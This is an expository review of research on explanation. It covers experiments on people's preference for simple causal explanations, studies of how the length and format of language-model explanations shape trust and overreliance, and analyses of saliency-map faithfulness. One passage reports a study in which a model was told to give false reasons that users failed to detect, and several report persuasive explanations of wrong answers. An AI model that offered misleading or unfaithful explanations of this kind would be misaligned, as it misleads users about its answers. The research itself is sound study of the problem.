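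People who chose the simpler explanation when it was clearly less likely also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. In the third experiment, 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, 75 aliens per disease, and later estimated how common each disease was. The disease that causes both symptoms affected 5 of the 75, or about 7%. When having two diseases was twice as likely as having this single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% for those who had chosen two. When having two diseases was ten times as likely, the averages were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the effect was clear when the two conditions were combined. The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates for the other diseases, or for the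 single disease when it was the likelier explanation or nearly so.

Lombrozo concluded that choosing an explanation had distorted the students' frequency estimates. But everyone in this experiment chose before estimating, so some students may have misjudged the frequencies while watching and chosen an explanation to match.

### Children and coloured chips

Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle*, gave children aged about four to six a similar problem with a toy. A blue chip turned on the toy's light and fan, a red chip turned on only the light, and a green chip turned on only the fan. The experimenter then pretended to knock over a bag of chips next to the toy, and the light and fan came on. She asked the children what had fallen in and said it might be one chip or two.

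When the bag held one blue, three red and three green chips, eight of the sixteen children said a blue chip, one said a red and a green, and seven gave another answer. When there were eighteen red and eighteen green chips, five said a blue chip and ten said a red and a green. The children therefore took the numbers into account but favoured the one-chip answer. A second experiment, in which a mechanical claw picked up the chips, gave similar results.

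Adults did not share this preference. With the first bag, six adults said blue and ten said red and green. With the last bag, one said blue and fifteen said red and green. Bonawitz and Lombrozo describe the two answers as equally likely for the first bag, but they count every outcome that includes the blue chip, with or without a second chip. If "a blue chip" means a blue chip alone, its probability is about 0.07, against 0.21 for one red and one green. On that reading, the adults leaned towards the more likely answer and the children towards the less likely one. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could work out the probabilities in this task, so they did not need to rely on simplicity.

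### Which causes people count

In the Treda experiments, the explanation with fewer causes in total also has fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo separated these two properties in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. They told participants that Treda's symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease. An alien can develop each of these independently, or can get both from a third disease, Hummel's. Participants could choose between the explanation that Hummel's disease had caused the other two and the explanation that Treda had developed the two independently and didn't have Hummel's. The first explanation has three diseases, of which only Hummel's is unexplained, while the second has two, both unexplained. Of the participants who saw this problem, 83% chose the explanation with three diseases.

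Other participants saw a chain, in which Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes both symptoms. The explanations with and without Hummel's disease then each have one unexplained cause, and 44% of participants chose the longer one, close to an even split. Only 36 people took part in this experiment, but a second one with 291 people gave the same pattern. Participants in the second experiment first saw which combinations of diseases 120 aliens had. For the chain, their choices followed the frequencies. For the other structure, they favoured the explanation with one unexplained cause by somewhat more than two to one beyond what the frequencies supported.

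These results also help separate a preference for fewer causes from a preference for easier sentences. In both problems, the explanation that includes Hummel's disease is three words shorter than its rival and avoids the phrase "does not have". If participants had preferred it only because it was easier to read, they should have favoured it in both problems, but they favoured it only when it reduced the number of unexplained causes.

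To test whether choosing an explanation distorts memory, Pacer and Lombrozo then had some people choose an explanation before estimating how often they had seen each combination of diseases, and had others estimate first. When the combinations matching the two explanations had appeared equally often, people who preferred the single origin overstated its share of the evidence, relative to those who preferred two origins, by about 14 aliens out of 120 if they had estimated first and by about 41 if they had explained first. The order also mattered when the evidence favoured two origins, but not when it favoured one. So committing to an explanation seems to change what people remember, at least when the evidence doesn't already support it. In each of these experiments, 43% to 57% of recruits passed the comprehension checks, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

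### Simplicity, complexity and fit

The probability of an explanation depends on how common its causes are and on how well they account for the evidence. In the Treda problem, both explanations account for the evidence perfectly, so only the first consideration matters. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, use a plane crash to show how the second can reverse the answer. Suppose that each kind of mechanical failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A failed landing system is then 1,000 times as likely as a failure of both the wings and the engine. But suppose that witnesses also saw black smoke from the engine. If a landing-system failure would produce a crash with smoke only once in 10,000 cases, while the double failure would always produce it, the odds become

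$$\frac{P(\text{landing system} \mid \text{crash, smoke})}{P(\text{wings and engine} \mid \text{crash, smoke})} = 1000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10}$$

and the explanation with two causes is ten times as likely.

Johnson and colleagues propose that people who don't have probabilities to go on treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. They told participants that one disease can cause either of two symptoms and that two other diseases can each cause one of them, without giving any probabilities. One group judged which kind of patient they would be more likely to meet at random, and favoured the patient with a single disease by an average of 2.19 on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction. A second group judged which patient was more likely to develop both symptoms, and favoured the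 one with two diseases by an average of 1.41.

The second result depends on the wording. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found the opposite. Participants put the chance of both symptoms at 81% for the single disease and 66% for the pair. In a further study, they reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to whether the scenario implies that symptoms occur independently. A patient has an 80% chance of both symptoms if one disease produces them together 80% of the time, but only a 64% chance if two diseases each independently produce one symptom 80% of the time. So the participants may have been making sensible inferences about the scenario instead of following a fixed rule that complex explanations fit better.

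People also rely less on simplicity when causes are unreliable. When diseases always produced their symptoms, Johnson and colleagues' participants favoured the single disease by 3.81 on the same scale. When each disease in the pair produced its symptom only 90%, 80% or 70% of the time, the preference fell to 3.00, 2.50 and 2.48 respectively. The researchers had adjusted the figures so both explanations still fitted the evidence about equally well. The preference was also stronger for physical systems than for social ones, where people expect events to have many causes. Both findings suggest that people rely on simplicity more for some problems than for others, though they clearly preferred a single cause even with the least reliable diseases.

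### Ignoring the causes that are absent

One form of the bias can arise from probabilistic reasoning alone, without any liking for simplicity. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, consider an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the first, and a winding malfunction causes only the second. Suppose that each fault is present in 80% of clocks, independently of the others. The researchers ask participants to compare "spring-plugs, but not gears or winding" with "gears and winding, but not spring-plugs":

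$$P(\text{spring-plugs only}) = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.032$$

$$P(\text{gears and winding only}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$$

The explanation with two faults is four times as likely as the explanation with one, because the one-fault explanation requires two working parts, and working parts are rare in these clocks. But people who consider only the faults that are present will compare 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and conclude that one fault is likelier. If each fault is present in only 20% of clocks, one fault is four times as likely as two. People who reason correctly should therefore prefer one fault when faults are rare, and prefer two just as strongly when faults are common.

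Few participants switched their preference as they should have when faults were common rather than rare. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour the single fault, the average was 1.84 when faults were rare and still 1.13 when they were common. Among the people whose answers could show a pattern, 43% preferred the single fault in both cases, and 14% made the correct switch.

The researchers then made the absent causes harder to ignore. In one scenario, a factory has used exactly four ounces of oil, machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. Here it matters that the other machines did not need oil, because refilling all three would have used eight ounces. In scenarios like this one, 34% of participants switched correctly, compared with 16% in scenarios where the absent causes would have made no difference. But 52% still preferred the single cause throughout.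 The unwarranted preference also shrank when the researchers described an absent cause as something with its own effects, such as a machine in low-power mode rather than off.

This account can't explain all of Lombrozo's results. In her 1:2 condition, people who considered only the diseases present would still have found the pair twice as likely as the single disease, yet two thirds chose the single disease. Ignoring absent causes adds to the preference for a single cause in some problems, but something else must also produce it.

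### When people prefer the complex explanation

Outside these controlled problems, people often like complexity. *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2017) cites a study by Zemla and colleagues (2017) of everyday explanations from the internet, in which the best ones tended to be fairly complex. It also reports that people fitting a curve to a set of points tend to choose one more complex than the data justify, and see complex curves as closer to the points even when they aren't.

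Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) and Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to rate how simple or complex explanations seemed. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo review earlier research in *Inside Ockham's Razor* and report that such studies most often find a preference for complexity, though the results vary. The usual preference for fewer causes is also less consistent than the Treda experiments suggest. According to the same review, Shimojo and colleagues (2020) found it only when they drew attention to simplicity, and Liefgreen and Lagnado (2023) found a clear preference only when participants drew diagrams of the causes.

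Some of this disagreement comes from the word "complex", which can describe an explanation with many causes or a detailed explanation of one cause. The problems being explained also differ. Treda's single disease accounts for both symptoms, so a second disease would add nothing, whereas a second cause of a war or a recession may account for something the first left out. Zemla and colleagues found in 2023 that people's preference for simplicity weakened, or their preference for complexity grew, when explanations included information about how the causes worked. This fits the idea that people object to causes whose contribution they can't see. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo think some preferences for complexity are sound responses to the probabilities, but they leave open whether all are.

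The evidence therefore supports a preference for fewer unexplained causes rather than for short explanations in general, and mainly in problems where each explanation already accounts for everything and the probabilities are hard to work out.

### Accuracy, economy and ease

People might prefer simple explanations because they think them more probable, or because they find them useful or pleasant for other reasons. The 2022 studies by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest both. In the first, 233 adults rated a one-disease and a two-disease explanation for either probability or satisfaction on a 100-point scale. They also estimated how common the diseases were and how often they would produce the symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for those estimates, participants still rated the one-disease explanation about 28 points higher on both measures. In the second study, another 233 adults were given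 the figures instead of estimating them. The one-disease explanation's advantage fell to 13 points for probability, but was still 24 points for satisfaction.

Giving people the figures roughly halved the effect of simplicity on how probable they thought an explanation was, but changed how satisfied they felt much less. A reader can apparently accept that a simple explanation is not especially likely and still find it better. This is close to the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, although the participants judged causes of illness, not accounts of a computation.

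That satisfaction may come partly from economy. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that an explanation with few unexplained causes is a compact way to store information for later use, because someone who knows the original cause can predict its effects and may be able to prevent them. If so, people should value a single origin more when it reliably produces its effects. In their fourth experiment, with 117 participants, people chose the single origin more often as the link between Hummel's disease and the other two became stronger. But even when the link was very weak, 53% chose it, compared with the 33% expected if people chose in proportion to the frequencies.

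Sehl, Denison and Friedman (2024) attribute the preference for simple explanations to a preference for efficient means. In seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 participants, some people judged simple and complex explanations of why an outcome had happened, and others judged the same options as methods for bringing it about. Both groups favoured the simple option when they had no statistics about the causes, and this preference often shrank or reversed when they did. This is good evidence that the preference extends beyond explanations. It doesn't show that people judge explanations by imagining them as methods, because a habit of avoiding unnecessary parts in both tasks would also produce similar judgments.

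Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also mention that simple explanations may seem more pleasing or more plausible because they take less effort to think about. This is difficult to test because explanations with fewer causes are usually easier to process. In Lombrozo's problem, the single disease is one name instead of two, and its probability needs no multiplication. Her fourth experiment comes closest to separating the number of causes from ease of processing. The added sentence removed the need to multiply without changing the number of causes, and the proportion choosing the single disease fell from 61% to 17%. Much of the apparent preference for one cause was therefore a response to the difficulty of judging the probability of two. But the added sentence also told participants directly that the pair was more common, so the experiment doesn't show that easier wording alone would have had the same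 effect.

### What carries over to explanations of AI systems

The finding that applies best to AI explanations is that people may judge an explanation by its simplicity when they can't easily work out how probable it is. Most readers of AI explanations are in this position. Lombrozo's fourth experiment suggests that giving readers the missing figure could help. For a heatmap or a circuit, this could be how much of the system's behaviour the named parts reproduce by themselves. None of these experiments tested this remedy on an AI explanation.

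An auditor who reads a one-cause explanation of a system's mistakes may also remember the cases as fitting the explanation better than they did. Forming an estimate before reading the explanation would be an easy precaution, since people who did so in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiment showed less of this distortion of memory.

Lombrozo's factor of four doesn't measure how much people overrate a short explanation of a network. Treda's diagnosis is a choice between rival causes, whereas a shorter and a fuller account of the same network are usually compatible. Lombrozo draws a similar contrast with older research in which people chose between cause A and causes A and B together. In that research, A could never be less probable than A and B together, because A is present whenever both are.

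Researchers who explain networks also count different things, such as pixels, features or components, while Pacer and Lombrozo's participants counted causes that nothing else in the explanation accounted for. People might therefore find a large circuit simpler than a much smaller one if everything in the large circuit follows from one input feature and the parts of the smaller one seem unrelated. The length of the text describing the circuit separately affects trust.

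The closest match to Treda's case is a dispute over whether two of a model's errors come from one mechanism or two separate ones. Researchers may favour the single mechanism more than the evidence supports.

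## How the length of an AI's explanation affects trust

The Treda experiments compared explanations by their number of causes, but people reading an AI's explanation also see its length. In one experiment that varied length directly, shortening a language model's explanation made people trust its answer less, the opposite of what we would expect if they found brief explanations more convincing. But people also rate short summaries above long, rambling reasoning, and the effect of length changes when they hear the text instead of reading it. Most of these explanations argue that an answer is right and don't claim to describe how the model reached it, so the experiments measure persuasion and provide little evidence about faithfulness.

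### Longer explanations and higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were right about 50% to 63% of the time.

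The researchers told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had no word limit, short ones used as few words as possible, and the briefest gave only the answer and the stated certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The median for the briefest was 9 words.

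People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements (Bayes factor over 100). A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times more likely if length affects confidence than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, so even a small effect can have a large one.

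Participants were more confident with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, where chance would give 50%. The data favoured no real difference between the two formats by about four to one. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, while another 122 people, who read the models' ordinary explanations, did so 59% to 60% of the time.

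However, the responses also differed in ways other than length. The bare statements gave no reasons, so people may have trusted the short explanations more than the bare statements because they included a reason. The long explanations contained more argument than the short ones and sometimes less hedging. In one example about colliding carts, the short version opens with "I am not sure", while the long version opens with "I am not completely sure" and ends with a sentence that supports the answer.

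A cleaner test would add words without adding content. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 study from outside AI that did this, in which Goldberg and colleagues found that people considered longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even though the content was the same. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that their own participants read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. That would be sensible with human writers, because those who write more have often made more effort or know more. But a language model can write a hundred words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

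*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation between the length of an AI assistant's answers and how much they persuaded people in the same condition (all correlations were 0.18 or less). This is weak evidence against a length effect, because the study did not set length directly. Answers grew by 21 words when the assistant added context, so length and context changed together.

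### Explanations of right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having an explanation at all changes what people do. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly. Participants saw answers from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. For wrong answers, the researchers asked it why the wrong answer was correct.

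The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer. The control condition is the first row, where they saw only a one-sentence answer.

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

An explanation without sources raised participants' accuracy by 11.0 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the model was wrong. In both cases, people gave the model's answer more often. The loss may be smaller than the gain because participants already agreed with 78% of the wrong answers before seeing any explanation. They also rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7.

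The average benefit of an explanation therefore depends on how often the model is right. If it is right in a proportion $a$ of cases, and people respond as they did in this experiment, the change in their accuracy is

$$11.0a - 4.6(1-a) \text{ percentage points}$$

This is 3.2 points when the model is right half the time and 9.4 points when it is right 90% of the time. A study with an accurate model can thus find that explanations help people, even if they only make people agree with the model more.

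Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and these misled participants less often. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time after an inconsistent explanation, compared with 16.7% after a consistent one. The researchers did not create these contradictions deliberately, so the questions with inconsistent explanations may also have differed in other ways.

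*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found larger effects in both directions. Its 80 participants, 16 in each of five groups, checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group read a short paragraph from ChatGPT, based on ten Wikipedia passages, explaining whether the claim was true. When ChatGPT was right, this group's accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for people without help. When ChatGPT was wrong, the group's accuracy was 35%, compared with 49% for people without help.

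Another group read the ten passages themselves, about 1,900 words per claim. This group was about as accurate overall as the group with explanations (73% against 74%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, it scored 54%. The shorter text misled people more in this comparison, the opposite of what the length effect would predict. But the ChatGPT paragraph also stated a verdict, unlike the passages, and that may matter more than length.

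### Text that seems faithful

People do rate shorter text more highly when the long version is hard to follow. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and it can be long and repetitive. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people one of four kinds of text, with 25 people for each kind:

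- raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1
- summaries of those traces, which another model wrote with a limit of 100 words
- explanations that the other model wrote afterwards, with the trace and answer in front of it
- correct traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts.

Each participant saw five simple questions about a person's life, with the facts needed to answer them, and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in the first three rows of the table and worse in the last two.

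| Item | Raw trace | Summary | Explained afterwards | Built by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces did worst on every item, and the differences from the summaries were statistically significant on all but mental demand (p = 0.055). The summaries were also better organised than the raw traces, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of length.

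Bhambri and colleagues use the second and third items to measure faithfulness, but these items measure only perceived faithfulness. Readers report whether they noticed gaps and whether the reasoning fits the facts in the question, and neither judgment involves comparing the text with the model's computation. The traces built by a program scored highest on both items, although the program worked independently of DeepSeek R1 and its output can't show how that model reached an answer. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to test the system itself, for example with ablations or counterfactuals. A raw trace may fail such a test too, but the model did at least produce it on the way to its answer.

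Readers can also fail to notice that an explanation is deliberately false. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) had 99 people judge a language model's suggestions for news headlines, written in eleven styles of response. For two of the styles, the researchers told the model to give a false reason. When participants rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). They ranked the false reasons lower only when they compared responses side by side, which people using a chatbot rarely do. Some participants named conciseness as a reason for trust. Leaving out the explanation made some people trust a response more and others trust it less. The researchers did not test whether the supposedly honest reasons were faithful.

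People's ratings of an explanation also differ from what they do with it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls the practical benefit of an explanation its utility and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured something close to utility. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in groups of 25, difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them for correctly judging whether the answers were right.

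| Explanation | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The "helpful" column shows the proportion of responses in which participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Arguments written afterwards by a different model scored highest, and raw traces scored lowest. Although participants rated the summary of a trace as more helpful than the raw trace, they accepted more answers, both right and wrong, with the raw trace, so shortening it made it, if anything, less persuasive.

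Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in their data people accepted wrong answers equally often with a raw trace and with no explanation. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since people accepted wrong answers 3.8 percentage points more often with it. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that increase amounts to about four judgments. Raw traces may even have helped people notice problems. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and most of the answers in those cases were wrong.

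Adding text can also lower trust if the text argues against the answer. In this study, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. Si and colleagues also found that showing both sides reduced this overreliance, but the people who saw both sides in their study did not see ChatGPT's own verdict, which could explain part of the reduction.

### Reading, listening and checking

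*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations shown on a screen with the same explanations read by a synthetic voice. A system answered factual questions from Wikipedia and was right half the time. The 75 participants in each condition accepted or rejected each answer, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The explanation was either the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer or the whole passage around it. The sentence took about 15 seconds to hear and the passage took 30 to 40.

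Listeners made the correct decision less often with the passage (70.4%) than with the sentence (75.6%), a statistically significant difference. Readers did slightly better with the passage (77.6%) than with the sentence (74.7%), but this difference was not significant. The passage worked significantly better on screen than in speech, probably because readers can reread or skip parts of it. About 65% of listeners thought the passage was too long, while more than 85% of readers thought it was the right length.

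Shorter explanations did not always take less effort to follow. The researchers also wrote one-sentence summaries that covered more of the passage but took no longer to hear than the original sentence. Listeners scored 71.3% with these summaries, and more of them complained about the length. Asking people whether the explanations helped would not have revealed most of these differences, since at least 80% of participants in every explanation condition said the responses were helpful.

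The longer text here did not make readers more credulous, unlike the long explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Readers accepted 30% of wrong answers when shown the passage and 32% when shown the sentence. This is most likely because an encyclopedia passage contains facts that readers can use to check the answer, whereas a model's explanation consists mostly of arguments for it. In one case, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams. According to the evidence, 30 teams play in two leagues of 15, so a careful reader could see the mistake, though many participants missed it.

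A very short addition can also help if it indicates how reliable the answer is. Listeners made the correct decision 57.2% of the time when they heard only the answer, and 68.1% of the time when they also heard the system's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match its real accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a similar remedy by keeping only the judgments in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases.

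In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. An explanation should then reduce overreliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one paid more.

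On this account, shortening an explanation helps when it saves the reader work and does harm when it removes what the reader needs to check the answer. A nine-word statement of certainty is easy to read but gives the reader nothing to check. A raw reasoning trace may contain plenty to check, but many readers won't make the effort. These experiments, however, concern whether an answer is correct. A person can check a proposed maze exit by tracing a route to it, but can rarely tell from an explanation's text whether it describes the model's computation.

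## Image heatmaps that highlight fewer pixels

Heatmaps of images are easier to check against a model's computation than written explanations, because researchers usually compute them from the network itself and can change the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Many look like noise, so researchers have tried to concentrate the scores on fewer pixels. One popular method gave much cleaner maps, but they looked nearly the same whichever class they were meant to explain. More recently, researchers have made maps sparser by training the network differently. People rated these maps much higher, but their gains on tests of faithfulness were small and uneven.

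### Computing and scoring a map

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog", and picks the class with the highest score. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score $f$ with respect to the image $x$. Its value at pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient of 2 means that brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel at once by starting at the score and working back through the layers to the image.

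The gradient only describes small changes. If a pixel has already raised the score as far as it can, its gradient may be close to zero even though the pixel mattered. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline $u$, such as an all-black picture, and the real image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(u + \alpha(x-u))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

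To measure how sparse a map is, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, borrowed the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. Take the absolute values of the $d$ pixel scores and sort them from smallest, $\phi_{(1)}$, to largest, $\phi_{(d)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\sum_j \phi_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

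Suppose one pixel in a four-pixel image has all the weight. It comes last in the order, so its factor is 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. If all four pixels have equal weight, each has a share of 0.25 and the four factors add up to 2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 0. If two pixels share the weight equally, the index is 0.5. The maximum for an image with $d$ pixels is $1 - 1/d$, which is very close to 1 for a photograph.

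The Gini index measures conciseness only. For faithfulness, researchers can use the removal test, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest. Blacking out pixels creates strange images, which might confuse the network whatever the pixels showed. A test called ROAD therefore replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. The summary score averages the fall in the output $f$ over $L$ rounds of removal:

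$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ rounds. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 over three rounds, the score is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3. A higher score means the pixels at the top of the map's ranking matter more to the output.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation in 2014 to get sharper pictures. Most image networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes through such a unit only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets any negative gradient to zero at these units.

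The method is meant to show only pixels that are evidence for a feature and ignore those that are evidence against it. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, notes that its maps have many more zero-valued pixels than the plain gradient. In a comparison by *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the guided map had fewer high-importance pixels and looked slightly sharper.

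A tiny network shows what this can leave out. Suppose one unit adds pixels 1 and 2, and another adds pixels 2, 3 and 4. Both units are active, and the score is the first sum minus the second.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The guided map is sparser, but it is wrong about three of the four pixels. It assigns zero to pixels 3 and 4, although brightening either one lowers the score, and it highlights pixel 2, which has no net effect.

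*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether several kinds of map depended on what the network had learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Gradient maps changed, but guided maps barely did, however many layers the researchers randomized. The guided maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without a trained network.

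In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Their guided maps looked somewhat different from those of a properly trained network, but still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, so someone inspecting the maps could easily find them convincing.

After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original map. A person looking only at the picture could miss the difference.

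Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided maps look so good. They begin with a simple network that has random weights and many small filters, each of which it applies to every patch of the image. A filter is active on a patch only if the two are at least slightly alike, so the average of the active filters looks like the patch. In the ordinary gradient, some of these filters have positive weights and others negative ones, and they cancel out, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones. The remaining filters then add up to a copy of each patch, and the map $s_k$ for any class $k$ is approximately the image itself:

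$$s_k(x) \approx x$$

After training, a network's filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the guided map redraws only part of the image. But the map is still nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, using VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The gradient maps differed far more than the guided maps did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

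Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the randomization test depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network and a trained one may both give maps of the digit. That similarity is not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, gradient and guided maps focused on the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both photographs.

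This is a good reply to the claim that guided maps don't depend on the network. But it doesn't solve the problem Nie and colleagues found, because they compared classes within one network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. Both results make sense if training stops the filters from responding to the baboon, since the guided map would then omit it too. So guided backpropagation may show which parts of an image pass through the filters, but it is poor evidence of why the network predicted one class over another.

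### Sparser maps from adversarial training

Researchers can also change the network instead of the explanation method. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image to make the network's error as large as possible, within a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. This training is meant to make the network resist attacks, but it also makes saliency maps sparser.

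Chalasani and colleagues explain why for a network with a single layer, which adds up the inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ to choose between two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The worst alteration moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the training loss becomes

$$g\Big(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

where $g$ is a function that never decreases. The first sum acts as a charge of $\varepsilon$ on each unit of weight. An input whose average association with the correct class is weaker than $\varepsilon$ costs more than it contributes, so on average training shrinks its weight towards zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the network would tend to drop an input of strength 0.02 and keep one of strength 0.3.

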